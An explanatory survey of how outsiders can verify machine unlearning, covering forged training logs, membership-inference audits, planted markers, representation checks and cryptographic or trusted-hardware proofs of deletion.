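# Verifying machine unlearning from outside the model

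## Why weights and training logs may not show that data was removed

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the influence of specified training data. Much of the demand for it comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and a model can memorise some of its training data. If the provider, who trains and runs the model, says it has removed a person's records, a verifier needs a way to check. The verifier may be that person, an auditor or a regulator.

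A neural network turns inputs into outputs by arithmetic on a long list of numbers, its weights. Training begins with random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step the provider draws a minibatch (a batch, for short) of b records from the dataset and computes a gradient for each one: the direction in which the weights would have to move for the model's error on that record to rise fastest. The provider then averages the gradients and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. If g₁, …, g_b are the gradients and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step, then

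new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + … + g_b) / b.

Most training runs pass through the whole dataset several times, so each record contributes to several steps. Every later step also starts from weights that the record has already changed.

The forget set is the training records to be removed, and the retain set is the rest. Exact unlearning retrains all or part of the model without the forget set. This takes a lot of compute, which schemes such as SISA reduce by training separate networks on separate shards of the data, so that deleting a record requires retraining only one network. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to resemble those of a model retrained without the forget set, for instance by subtracting the updates that the provider stored when it first trained on those records.

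How much a verifier can learn depends on what the provider shares. At minimum, the verifier sees the model's outputs and can use them for membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given record was in the training data. The provider might also disclose the weights, or a training log that records the successive weights and the batch of data used at each step. With still more access, the verifier has some control over the computation itself and can constrain the training or receive proof of how it ran. Of these four, weights and logs seem the most direct evidence, because the weights are the product of training and the log is its history.

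### Different data, same weights

Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 10, and a learning rate of 0.1. A batch of three records with gradients 1, 6 and 2 has an average gradient of 3, so the step moves the weight to 9.7. A batch with gradients 3, 4 and 2 has the same average, so it also moves the weight to 9.7. If the record with gradient 6 belongs to someone who wants it removed, a verifier cannot tell from the weight of 9.7 whether the provider used that record.

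Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) built a general argument on this in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. If training can produce the same weights with or without a record, the weights cannot show whether the record was used. In the simplest case, two people contribute identical records and one withdraws. The provider could have produced exactly the same model using the other person's copy. In realistic models, the records differ and thousands or billions of weights must match at once, so the weights usually match only approximately.

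The argument poses the most serious problem for approximate unlearning, which is usually defined as producing weights close to those that training without the forget set could have produced. If the original weights already meet this definition, the provider satisfies it by doing nothing, and the same model counts both as having unlearned the forget set and as not having unlearned it.

A defender of approximate unlearning could argue that, because retraining is random, the better definitions compare the distribution of models that unlearning might produce with the distribution that retraining might produce. Thudi and colleagues reply that a provider could choose how often it draws each substitute batch so that the two distributions match. This works only if the verifier accepts any rule for drawing batches, however contrived, and an honest provider who retrains does not need a contrived rule.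 However, a verifier who sees only the finished weights cannot see which rule was used.

### Rewriting the log

A log seems to close this gap, because it lists the batches. The idea comes from proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The verifier loads the weights logged at step t, repeats the step on the batch that the log names, and measures the distance between the result and the weights logged at step t + 1. A log is valid if, at every step,

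distance(logged weights at t + 1, recomputed weights at t + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the verifier sets. It has to leave some room for reproduction error, the small numerical difference that appears when someone recomputes an honest training step. A provider claiming exact unlearning could then submit a valid log in which no batch contains a record from the forget set.

Thudi and colleagues call such a log a proof-of-unlearning, and they introduce it to show that it does not work. Proof-of-learning guards against a thief who has stolen a finished model and would have to invent an entire path to it from random weights. A provider who wants to avoid a deletion request already has that path, so it can leave every set of weights as it was and change only the batches listed at the steps that used the record. In the example above, it can change the entry "from 10 to 9.7 on the batch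 with gradients 1, 6 and 2" to "from 10 to 9.7 on the batch with gradients 3, 4 and 2", and recomputing the step still gives 9.7. Presenting a log that lists different data but accounts for the same weights is called forging. Each check starts from the logged weights, so small mismatches at one step do not carry over to the next.

Large batches make suitable substitutes more likely, because averages cluster. Let μ be the mean gradient over the population from which the records come, and let σ² be the variance of a single record's gradient, summed over all the weights. The average over b independently drawn records has variance σ²/b, and Markov's inequality applied to the squared distance gives

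P(‖batch average − μ‖ ≥ ε) ≤ σ² / (bε²).

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.1 for a batch of 1,000 and 0.01 for a batch of 10,000. If two batches are both within ε of μ, they are within 2ε of each other, so either can replace the other at a tolerance of 2ε.

The guarantee weakens quickly over a whole log because every step has to succeed. If each step has a 0.01 probability of failing, the lower bound on the probability of success over 1,000 steps is about 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.00004. Raising that bound to roughly 0.9 takes batches of a million examples. The real probability may be far higher than the bound, because the inequality is crude and a cheating provider has to replace only the batches that contained the forget set.

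### How far the theorem reaches

Thudi and colleagues use this bound to prove that, for any tolerance above zero, a provider can extend almost every dataset to a larger, still finite one that a second dataset can forge, even though the two share no records. The theorem assumes that the provider can keep drawing new records and choose any batch size. Thudi and colleagues infer from it that unlearning is not well-defined over the logs of minibatch training.

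The existence of a forgeable dataset defeats a definition meant to cover every finite dataset, because one counterexample is enough, but it is much weaker evidence about any particular provider. The theorem fixes the tolerance first, and the provider then enlarges the dataset and the batches until the averages cluster tightly enough to meet it. A real provider facing a deletion request has a dataset of fixed size and a log that already records the batch sizes. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, add that nobody can sample endlessly from the underlying population, and that only finitely many digital images exist, whereas the theorem needs every individual record to have probability zero. The original proof also does not establish what the forgeable datasets look like. Finding out whether a particular provider's log is forgeable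 therefore requires examining actual models.

Forging a step is easiest when the record matters least to it. In a batch of 10,000, for example, one record supplies only a ten-thousandth of the average. Thudi and colleagues see this as a kind of plausible deniability and suggest that a run forgeable in this way may leak less about individual records. But a forgeable record may still have influenced the finished model, because the tolerance applies to one step at a time, and small differences early in training can lead to quite different weights at the end.

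Their experiment used LeNet5, a small image classifier, and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For training steps whose batch contained one chosen record, they measured how closely a batch without that record could reproduce the logged weights. Over 100 trials with batches of 1,000, varying the record and the stage of training, the error stayed near 10⁻⁶. When the substitutes came from a pool of only 1,000 records, a sixtieth of the training set, the error was still below 10⁻⁴. Batch size affected the error much more than pool size did, as expected from the bound.

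These were separate steps rather than a complete forged log, and Thudi and colleagues presented them as initial results. The experiment doesn't give the error of an honest step for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a verifier would notice an error of 10⁻⁶.

### How much error to allow

One answer is to require that a forged update match the real one exactly. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions that prove a step unforgeable when they hold, and a verifier can check them efficiently on the weights logged at that step. In a talk on the work, Baluta described an unforgeable step as one where no two training samples give the same update, and suggested that courts could use the test to decide whether a company had trained on copyrighted material. The conditions held at every checkpoint the team sampled, including ones that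 the earlier method had classed as forgeable. The two findings are compatible because other samples can give nearly the same update even when none gives exactly the same one.

Baluta and colleagues also found that the small errors introduced by near doubles grow during training into clearly different final models. A verifier could try to exploit this by recomputing long stretches of a log instead of single steps. But rounding errors from honest training also accumulate over long stretches, so this approach is safe only where those errors are zero.

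Suliman and colleagues accept a requirement of zero recomputation error for high-stakes settings such as medical models, but regard it as unrealistic as a general rule. The argument for it is that recomputing with the same random seeds, software and hardware should reproduce every digit, so any discrepancy suggests cheating. But computers round their results, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and software for graphics processors commonly picks whichever order of additions runs fastest at the time. With that feature switched off, recomputing a LeNet run gave zero error on the same type of processor, but an error of 10⁻⁶ between an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100.

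Their main contribution was to measure honest error systematically. They trained four networks, with 1,601 to about 5.7 million weights, on tables, images and text. They then recomputed every logged step ten times and kept the largest discrepancy. In float32, the ordinary 32-bit number format, the error was about 10⁻⁸ for LeNet with batches of 100 and no more than 10⁻⁶ for a small transformer, which had the largest error of the four networks. LeNet's error rose to about 9 × 10⁻⁶ in float16 and 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ in bfloat16, the coarser 16-bit formats that providers use for speed.

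They then ran the known forging methods on the same logs. Where every record in a batch had to be replaced, the error in the forged steps was at least four orders of magnitude larger than the largest honest error in float32 and float16, and two orders of magnitude larger in bfloat16. A verifier with a sensible tolerance would catch all of these forgeries.

Replacing a single record is easier, and it is also the typical deletion request. In bfloat16 with batches of 100, some forgeries of one record came within the range of honest error, while others missed by a factor of about ten. In more precise formats, the forgery error ranged from ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest error. Suliman and colleagues traced much of the variation to how well the model already handled the record. Early in training, the record's gradient is large and a good match is hard to find. Later, the gradient is often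 close to zero, so many other records could replace it. This helps the verifier, because the provider has to forge every appearance of the record, including the early ones, and one bad match is enough to expose the forgery. But to be sure of finding that match, the verifier has to recompute every training step, which may be infeasible for a large language model.

Setting the tolerance is also difficult. Suppose a verifier calibrates on an RTX 4090, sees errors of 10⁻⁸ and uses that as the tolerance. An honest provider who trained on a V100 could fail the check. If the verifier raises the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ to accommodate such providers, it accepts errors about as large as those Thudi and colleagues reported for LeNet5 with batches of 1,000. Suliman and colleagues conclude that an informed verifier can detect existing forgeries. This is convincing for whole batches, but less so for one record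 in a run that used low-precision arithmetic, given their own measurements.

Better forgeries may also be possible. All the methods tested so far take their substitutes from the provider's existing data. Suliman and colleagues studied whether invented records could match a gradient exactly. For fully connected networks, they proved that this is impossible when the batch contains only one record. With larger batches, under certain conditions on the size of the network, infinitely many matching batches exist, but they may not contain legitimate data, such as images whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. They conjecture that finding legitimate ones is computationally infeasible, but nobody has proved this.

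Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approached the same question by asking how much of the space of possible records would serve as a forgery. For linear regression on records with d features, inside a region of radius R, the share of the space that matches a given gradient to within ε is at most

(d / (d − 1)) × (ε / R²).

With ten features, ε = 0.01 and R = 10, that is about one part in 9,000. For a broad class of smooth models, the volume shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d − r)/2), up to a constant. Here r bounds the number of directions in which changing the record barely changes its gradient. If the data distribution is reasonably well behaved, a randomly drawn record is then very unlikely to work.

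The rarity result is consistent with the clustering of batch averages, because Thudi and colleagues hold the tolerance fixed and let the batch grow, while Dixit and colleagues let the tolerance shrink. The rarity result has two limits. The constant in the general bound grows with the number of features, so for a fixed tolerance the bound becomes useless for high-dimensional data such as images and text. More seriously, a cheating provider does not draw data at random. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that a forger can construct matching points by solving the equations directly. They hope that such points would look odd beside real data and that statistical tests on the submitted batches would expose them.

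Each of these defences works only if the verifier has the log and the data. Checking whether a step is unforgeable requires the logged weights and the candidate records. To measure a step's error, the verifier must rerun it on the batch named in the log, and testing for odd records requires the records themselves. A verifier who has only the finished model cannot run any of these checks, so the original objection to inspecting weights alone still applies in full.

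### Auditing the procedure

Thudi and colleagues considered fixing the log by adding rules. Forbidding changes to the log achieves little, since the provider can write a new log that forges the old one. Allowing each provider to train only once might work in principle, but they saw no easy way to enforce it. They turned instead to verifiable computation, which lets an outsider confirm that a computation ran as stated.

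Even checking the computation in every training step may not show that the data was removed. A provider could use the old log to find substitute batches without the forgotten record, then actually train on them. Every computation would be genuine, but the record would still have guided the choice of its replacements. A verifier therefore also needs to check where the batches came from.

*zkUnlearner*, a framework for cryptographic proofs of unlearning, uses publicly verifiable randomness to choose the records in each batch, so the provider can't choose them. According to *zkUnlearner* (2025), this greatly reduces the number of batches a forger can try. It is harder to show that the remaining chance of an approximate forgery is negligible, because that chance depends on the model's architecture, the dataset's size and distribution, and how much error the verifier tolerates.

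The same reasoning applies to methods with mathematical guarantees. Certified unlearning comes with a proven bound on how distinguishable the resulting model is from one trained without the forget set, but the bound applies only if the provider ran the algorithm, and a verifier cannot tell from the weights whether it did. Thudi and colleagues expect that checking this would be too expensive for an ordinary user and suggest that a trusted regulator might do it on users' behalf. They regard a claim of unlearning as auditable only if it is a claim that the provider followed a particular procedure, designed from the start to let outsiders examine how it was carried out.

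## Membership tests as evidence that data is gone

A verifier with no log can still query the model. Training reduces a model's error on the records it uses, so unusually high confidence on a record suggests that the record was in the training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) used this to build a test that needs only the model's outputs. They tried it on classifiers from Google's and Amazon's commercial services, using datasets that included hospital discharge records, and found that the outputs can reveal whether a person's record was in the training data. Researchers now also use membership inference to check unlearning, and commonly count a deleted record as forgotten if the test no longer identifies it as training data.

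### Scoring a record

High confidence means little without a comparison. Almost any competent classifier will recognise a clear photograph of a horse, whether or not it trained on that photograph. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues therefore introduced a likelihood-ratio test, in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), that compares how models treat one particular record when it is in the training data and when it is not. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapted it to unlearning:

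1. The verifier trains many "shadow" models on data like the provider's. Some train on the record and then go through the provider's unlearning algorithm. The others train without it.
2. For each shadow model, the verifier notes the probability p that the model gives the record's correct label, and converts it to a score, log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out probabilities close to 0 or 1.
3. The verifier fits a normal curve to the scores of each group.
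4. The verifier scores the provider's model in the same way and divides the height of the "unlearned" curve at that score by the height of the "trained without it" curve.

Suppose the unlearned group's scores average 3, the other group's average 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the provider's model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, its score is 2.94. At that score, the unlearned group's curve is about 6.6 times as high as the other group's, so the verifier concludes that the model probably trained on the record. If unlearning had worked perfectly, the two curves would coincide and the verifier could only guess.

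To run this test, the verifier needs similar data, both of the provider's algorithms and enough compute for the shadow models. The provider may also have reasons to refuse access. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026) point out in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* that a curious auditor can infer sensitive properties of a model and its training data even with limited access.

### Hits and misses

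A ratio well above 1 is evidence that the record still affects the model, but a ratio near 1 is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the test may be too crude to detect a remaining effect.

Hayes and colleagues measured how much the choice of test matters. They trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. They ran each unlearning algorithm on 40 forget sets of 200 images per classifier, which produced 10,240 models per algorithm. They then compared the likelihood-ratio test with an average-case test, which applies a single decision rule to every record. Before unlearning, both tests were right more than 78% of the time, against 50% for guessing. After unlearning with the two best algorithms, the average-case test's accuracy fell below 55%, which a provider could present as nearly complete removal. On the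 same models, the likelihood-ratio test's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the average-case test's.

The gap was also large for PaLM 2, a Google language model that the team fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 planted ones. When they tried to remove invented personal details or false answers, the likelihood-ratio test stayed above 80% accuracy. On the image models, the test that needs less compute ranked the unlearning algorithms in a similar order, so a developer could use it to choose between two methods, but not to measure how much either leaves behind.

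Hits also need interpreting, because they can show that data was in the training set without showing that the model can still reproduce it. When the planted examples were random strings, the test's accuracy fell after two passes of unlearning, then returned to its original level by the tenth because the algorithm had overshot and made the model's error on the deleted strings conspicuously high. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) distinguishes between privacy, which is about whether a deleted record's existence leaks, and efficacy, which is about whether the provider removed the record.

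Even the stronger test can give different results for the same person's record. Hayes and colleagues chose a photograph whose two curves were well separated and produced 100 models that had unlearned it, differing only in the order of the training data. The test failed to detect the photograph in ten of them.

Sun, Wei and Zou (2026), in *SMI*, give a more general reason to distrust a test's failure to detect a record. They prove that unlearned records occupy different positions in a model's feature space (the numerical descriptions it computes of its inputs) from records it never trained on. A test that sorts records only into members and non-members therefore has no category for unlearned records, and counting every undetected record as forgotten makes unlearning look better than it is. This is also a reason to apply the unlearning algorithm to the shadow models, as Hayes and colleagues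 do.

A verifier can at least check a membership test before treating a negative result as evidence that the data is gone. According to *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026), a reliable test should identify the forget set as training data in the original model, and the same records count as non-members in a model retrained without them. Checking the test on the original model takes little compute, but checking it on a retrained model requires the retraining that approximate unlearning is meant to avoid.

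### From error rates to a bound on ε

The bound that comes with certified unlearning limits how well any such test can do. Let U be the unlearned model and R a model that some reference procedure makes from the retain set alone. Both are random, because training is. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every forget set and every set S of possible models,

P(U ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(R ∈ S) + δ, and P(R ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(U ∈ S) + δ.

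When ε and δ are both 0, the two distributions are identical. Larger values allow them to differ more. This ε is unrelated to the tolerance for recomputed training steps.

A membership test sorts models into those that produce a hit and those that don't. If S is the set of models that produce a hit, P(U ∈ S) is the test's true positive rate and P(R ∈ S) is its false positive rate. With δ = 0, the definition then gives

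ε ≥ ln(true positive rate / false positive rate).

Membership tests can refute a certificate but cannot confirm one. A test with a 30% true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate shows that ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4. That would refute a claim of ε = 1, which allows a true positive rate of at most 2.7% at the same false positive rate. If the two rates are equal, the lower bound is ln 1 = 0, which is compatible with every ε.

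### Auditing unlearning algorithms

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) used this reasoning to test several algorithms in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. Estimating the two error rates directly takes many trials. With ten runs, a simple comparison of two forget sets gave a lower bound on ε of zero even when it made no mistakes. They instead tested many records at once. In each run, the auditor randomly picks half of a pool of candidate records, trains a model on that half and the retain set, and then unlearns that half. The auditor then uses the resulting model to guess which records were in that half, abstaining on the hardest cases. If ε were small, the auditor would be very unlikely to guess thousands of records much better than chance, so a few runs can support a very large lower bound.

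The auditor knows the starting weights and the order of the data, but not the other random choices. The final bound is half of what the guesses imply, because the method compares unlearned models with one another, and each may differ from the reference by ε.

The main experiments used CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, with a pool of 4,500 images. A smaller set used a model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. For each algorithm without a valid guarantee, the team made 50 runs to calibrate the guesses and ten to evaluate them. A run took 45 minutes to an hour, so auditing one algorithm on a small network took about two days of processor time. These were the bounds, at 95% confidence and with forget sets drawn at random:

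| Algorithm | CIFAR-100 | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based: one correction, computed from the curvature of the error | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Fine-tuning: further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent: raising the error on the forget set, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Model clipping (certified): shrinking the weights and adding noise, then fine-tuning | about 0 | not tested |

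The Hessian-based result best shows why this kind of audit is useful. The method has a certificate, but the proof assumes a convex error function, roughly one shaped like a single bowl, and a neural network's error function isn't convex. The audit detected the failure without anyone examining the proof.

The bound describes the forget set of 2,250 images as a whole, not the exposure of any one image. It also depends on the data. When the forget set came mostly from different categories than the retain set, the bound for the Hessian-based method fell from 142.5 to 10. Extra noise reduced the bound to 0.20, but accuracy on new images dropped from 51% to 19%, so a model can come close to passing just because it performs poorly.

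Passes are harder to interpret. Model clipping produced a bound near 0 at every setting, including one where the certificate guaranteed only ε = 10⁵. That allows an outcome to be e^100,000 times as likely after unlearning as it would be without the data, which is practically no guarantee. The noise may have removed far more than the proof requires, or the audit may have failed to detect what was left.

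The audit's design makes the second explanation hard to exclude. To have any chance against the certified algorithms, Sarmasarkar and colleagues had to group the candidate images into six large batches and train 50 models for each of the 20 ways to choose half of them. Even perfect guesses on six batches over ten runs would establish an ε of only about 4. The audit also gave low bounds for rewind-to-delete, another certified method, which returns to an earlier checkpoint, trains on the retain set and adds noise. But the original model in that test was only about 4% accurate and may have memorised little. On simpler problems with convex errors, the audit came closer to the certificates, giving a bound of about 10 for one mechanism with a target ε of 100.

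In any case, a pass, like a certificate, counts only if the provider actually runs the algorithm on the model that customers use.

### The dispute over fine-tuning

A few weeks before this audit, *Auditing Machine Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported on ten unlearning methods across six datasets, using a framework that needs neither retrained models nor large numbers of shadow models. Ye, Zhu and colleagues too found that Hessian-based methods fail, even when they are formally certified. But they concluded that fine-tuning can unlearn effectively, whereas Sarmasarkar and colleagues got a bound of about 80 for it on CIFAR-100.

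Theoretical work supports the less optimistic result. *Understanding Fine-Tuning in Approximate Unlearning* analyses linear regression and finds that a fine-tuned model can have no error on the retain set and still fail to forget. If the original model already fits the retain set perfectly, the gradients on that set are zero, so further training on it doesn't change the weights.

The two audits may also apply different standards. Sarmasarkar and colleagues combine faint traces from thousands of images, and their auditor has unusually detailed knowledge of the training run. A method could leave traces too faint for a less informed test to detect and still fail theirs. "Fine-tuning" may also refer to different procedures in the two studies. Still, detecting the data with a controlled error rate is stronger evidence than another test's failure to detect it, so plain fine-tuning is poor evidence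 of removal.

### When there is nothing to compare with

These likelihood-ratio experiments all relied on models trained without the tested records, which an outsider testing a commercial model rarely has. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this makes ordinary membership claims unsound. They were writing about copyright lawsuits, but someone who claims that a provider ignored a deletion request has the same problem. To be convincing, that person must show how often the test would report the record as present if the provider had trained without it. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model many times on a dataset the outsider cannot see.

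The usual substitutes don't solve the problem. A newspaper could compare its articles with ones published after the model's training data ends, but newer articles cover different events, and that alone may make the model respond differently. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the difference, but it limits the test to articles from a short period, which the provider may never have collected.

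Unpublished drafts look more promising, because they resemble the published text and were never available for training. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes the rest of the web. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained on none of the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia use the name. A provider could therefore honestly retrain without the books and still fail the test. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that even retraining from scratch cannot demonstrate unlearning to an outside observer. A provider might also dispute a positive result by presenting a forged log, a situation that *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examines.

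### Planting markers before training

Zhang and colleagues propose creating the comparison in advance. The owner of a web page picks a string at random from a large set of candidates and hides it in the page's code, where a crawler will collect it but people are unlikely to read or copy it. Later, the owner ranks all the candidates by the model's error on them, lowest first. If the model trained without the string, the random choice had no effect on the model, so the chosen string is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. Its chance of ranking in the top k of N candidates is at most k/N. Treating a place in the top ten of 1,000 as evidence of training therefore gives a false positive rate of at most 1%, without retraining a model.

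Markers also make a miss more informative. If the string ranked near the top before the deletion request, the test was evidently strong enough to find it, so its later disappearance is some evidence that the marker is gone. The owner still has to infer what happened to the rest of the page, because the test gives direct evidence only about the marker.

David Sommer and colleagues proposed Athena, a scheme for verifying unlearning, in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020). A small fraction of users mark their own records by changing four pixels or words and giving the records a false label. Each user has a different pattern and label, which the model learns to associate. After asking for deletion, the user submits new inputs with the same pattern and counts how often the model returns the false label.

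Suppose the model returns the false label 80% of the time if the provider kept the data and 10% of the time if the provider deleted it. If the user sends ten independent queries and accuses the provider of keeping the data when at least five return the false label, the chance of a false accusation is about 0.2%, and the chance of missing a provider that kept the data is about 0.6%. More queries reduce both error rates.

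The scheme works only for people who marked their data before training, and it requires them to submit some false labels. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also cite later work showing that a dishonest provider can game it. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) list watermarks, canaries and model seeds among the other signals verifiers can insert, and note that such methods must be arranged in advance.

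### Looking inside the model

Zhou and colleagues also showed that a provider can pass output-based tests without changing the model's internals. They propose checking the model's representations instead, which are the lists of numbers its layers compute from an input. The verifier receives the original model, the supposedly unlearned one, the forget set, an equal number of retained records and a reference set. The verifier runs both models in software that exposes the representations, and needs no weights, gradients or training logs.

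For each record, the verifier measures four changes between the two models: which units are most active, how far the representation has moved, which reference records are its nearest neighbours, and how closely it resembles reference records with the same label. Ordinary retraining would change these too, so the verifier looks for larger changes in the forget set than in the retained records. It repeatedly shuffles which records count as forgotten to see what effects chance would produce. It accepts the provider's claim if the second-largest of the four effects exceeds a threshold set by those shuffles, so one odd measurement is not enough for acceptance.

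On three image datasets, the check's average accuracy was 98.9% for requests to remove a whole class, such as every photograph of one person, and 94.9% for requests to remove individual samples. It rejected more than 99% of submissions that only imitated the expected outputs. But in a test on CIFAR-10, when the provider removed only three quarters of the requested data, the check still accepted the claim for 84% of class requests and 65% of sample requests.

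The accuracy figures also depend on what counts as a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues score the representation check as correct when it accepts a properly executed unlearning algorithm. One such algorithm is SCRUB, which alters the model's predictions on the forget set while trying to preserve those on the retain set. SCRUB was one of the two algorithms that looked best under Hayes and colleagues' average-case test but left clear traces under the likelihood-ratio test. The representation check is therefore better evidence that a provider ran an unlearning procedure than that the procedure removed the data's influence.

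Zhou and colleagues tested only image models and assumed that the software faithfully extracts the representations from the model the provider submits. The check does not cover fabricated representations or establish that the provider later deploys the same model.

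## Cryptographic proofs that unlearning was carried out

A verifier who inspects logs, outputs or representations has to trust that the provider handed over genuine ones. Cryptographic schemes reduce the need for this trust. The provider commits to its dataset and model in advance, then proves each computation it performs on them without revealing the data or the weights to the verifier.

The provider fixes the dataset and model by publishing a short fingerprint of each, called a commitment. A commitment must be binding, so that the provider cannot later present different data with the same fingerprint. It must also be hiding, so that nobody can work out the data from the fingerprint. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a fixed-length number and makes it infeasible to find two files with the same number. A bare hash hides the data only when there are too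 many possible inputs to try one by one, so many schemes mix in a random number.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden values is true and reveals nothing else about them. Here, the statement is that running an agreed program on the committed dataset produces the committed model. The provider rewrites the program as additions and multiplications of whole numbers. The proof system encodes these operations in polynomials that satisfy an equation only if every operation is correct, and the verifier checks the equation at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so with a degree of 100 million and about 2²⁵⁶ points to choose from, a false equation passes with a probability below 10⁻⁶⁹. Whole-number arithmetic gives the same answer on every machine, so the verifier does not have to allow for reproduction error.

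### Deleting one record of four

Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, gave the first cryptographic definition of verifiable unlearning and built a scheme that satisfies it. Suppose the dataset is the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12, each from a different person, and the "model" is their average, 6.

1. The provider hashes each record together with an identifier. It publishes commitments to the list of training records, to an empty list of deleted records and to the model.
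2. It proves that it knows four records and a model w that match these commitments, and that 4 × w equals the sum of the records.
3. The person who supplied 12 asks for its removal. The provider moves the hash of 12 to the deleted list, computes the new average, 4, and publishes new commitments.
4. It proves that the new training list is the old one without the deleted record, that the two lists have no record in common, and that 3 × w now equals the sum of the remaining records.
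5. It gives the person a short chain of hashes confirming that 12 is on the deleted list. Since the lists do not overlap, 12 cannot be on the training list.

Every later update needs a proof that it adds no data from the deleted list. The people who asked for deletions, or an auditor they trust, must check every proof, because an unchecked update could add deleted data back.

For a real model, the programs in steps 2 and 4 are whole training or unlearning runs. Step 2 matters most for approximate unlearning, which starts from the existing weights, because adjusting those weights for the deleted record is meaningless if they came from some other dataset.

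The formal definition is a game in which a cheating provider chooses all the records and produces all the commitments and proofs. The provider wins if every proof passes and a record it proved deleted is back in the dataset after a later update. A scheme is secure if no provider with feasible computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that their scheme is secure if the hash function and the proof system are secure.

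The game concerns which records are on the list, not how much they still influence the weights. The definition accepts any unlearning program that both sides agreed on beforehand. The team implemented retraining, subtraction of stored updates, and gradient ascent. For a linear regression on 100 records, proving the removal of ten took 4 minutes 58 seconds with retraining and 53 seconds with gradient ascent. But the faster proof may be much less useful. Sarmasarkar and colleagues found large traces of the forget set in their audit of gradient ascent on CIFAR-100, and a valid proof would confirm only that the provider had run that method.

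### Taking the choice of batches away from the provider

*zkUnlearner* uses a verifiable random function to keep the provider from picking substitute batches. The provider registers a public key and keeps the matching secret key. The function takes the secret key and an input string, and produces a random-looking number and a proof that the number is correct, which anyone can check with the public key. These numbers determine which records go into each batch. A provider choosing freely from 1,024 records has about 3 × 10²³ possible batches of ten, but the function limits it to 103 in each pass through the data. The input strings must also be outside the provider's control, or it could try many and keep whichever gave the most convenient batches.

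Deletion works differently here too. The committed dataset never changes, and the provider commits to an additional list of bits, one per record. In the example, deleting 12 changes the bits from 1, 1, 1, 1 to 1, 1, 1, 0, and the model becomes

(1 × 2 + 1 × 4 + 1 × 6 + 0 × 12) / (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 4.

At the next deletion, the provider has to multiply the new bits by the old ones, so a 0 can never return to 1. Outsiders cannot tell which records were deleted, or how many. With one bit per feature, a person could have a face removed from a photograph while the rest of the image stays in the training data. The bits add only 0.17% to the size of the computation for a small neural network.

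The training itself makes the proof slow to produce. Proving a single training step took 0.94 seconds for a batch of 50 records and a network with four inputs and four hidden neurons. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so proving ten passes over 60,000 records would take about three hours even for a network this small.

### Relying on a chip

*Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) avoids this overhead by relying on trusted hardware. The proof is a digital signature from an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area of memory that the provider's other software cannot tamper with. The provider trains the model inside the enclave using SISA. When someone requests a deletion, the enclave retrains the affected parts of the model and signs a statement linking the new model's hash to the remaining data.

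Because the enclave runs ordinary training code, Weng and colleagues could train on 56,073 records, one of five shards of a purchase dataset. But the verifier has to trust Intel's hardware and assume that the programs inside the enclave have no bugs. The design also does not cover side-channel attacks, which steal an enclave's secret keys by observing how it runs. Enclave memory was also limited, to about 94 MB in a widely used version. Weng and colleagues left faster specialised processors to future work.

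### Proving an edit without proving the training

*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) handles a much larger model, but in a setting that reverses the usual roles. A company distributes a model, people's devices adapt it to their private data, and the company later wants evidence that each device has removed a forget set. The company publishes a list of the 4% of weights in certain layers that are most closely tied to that set. Each device sets these weights to zero and adjusts the others by a fixed formula to preserve accuracy on its owner's data.

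The proof only checks that the new weights satisfy the linear equations that define the right answer. This avoids repeating the calculation, much as one can confirm that x = 4 solves 3x = 12 without dividing. Generating the proof took about two hours for ViT-B/16, an image classifier. Scaling up from small pieces of the computation, Maheri and colleagues estimate that proving a full retraining of the same model would take 25 million hours, or more than 2,800 years.

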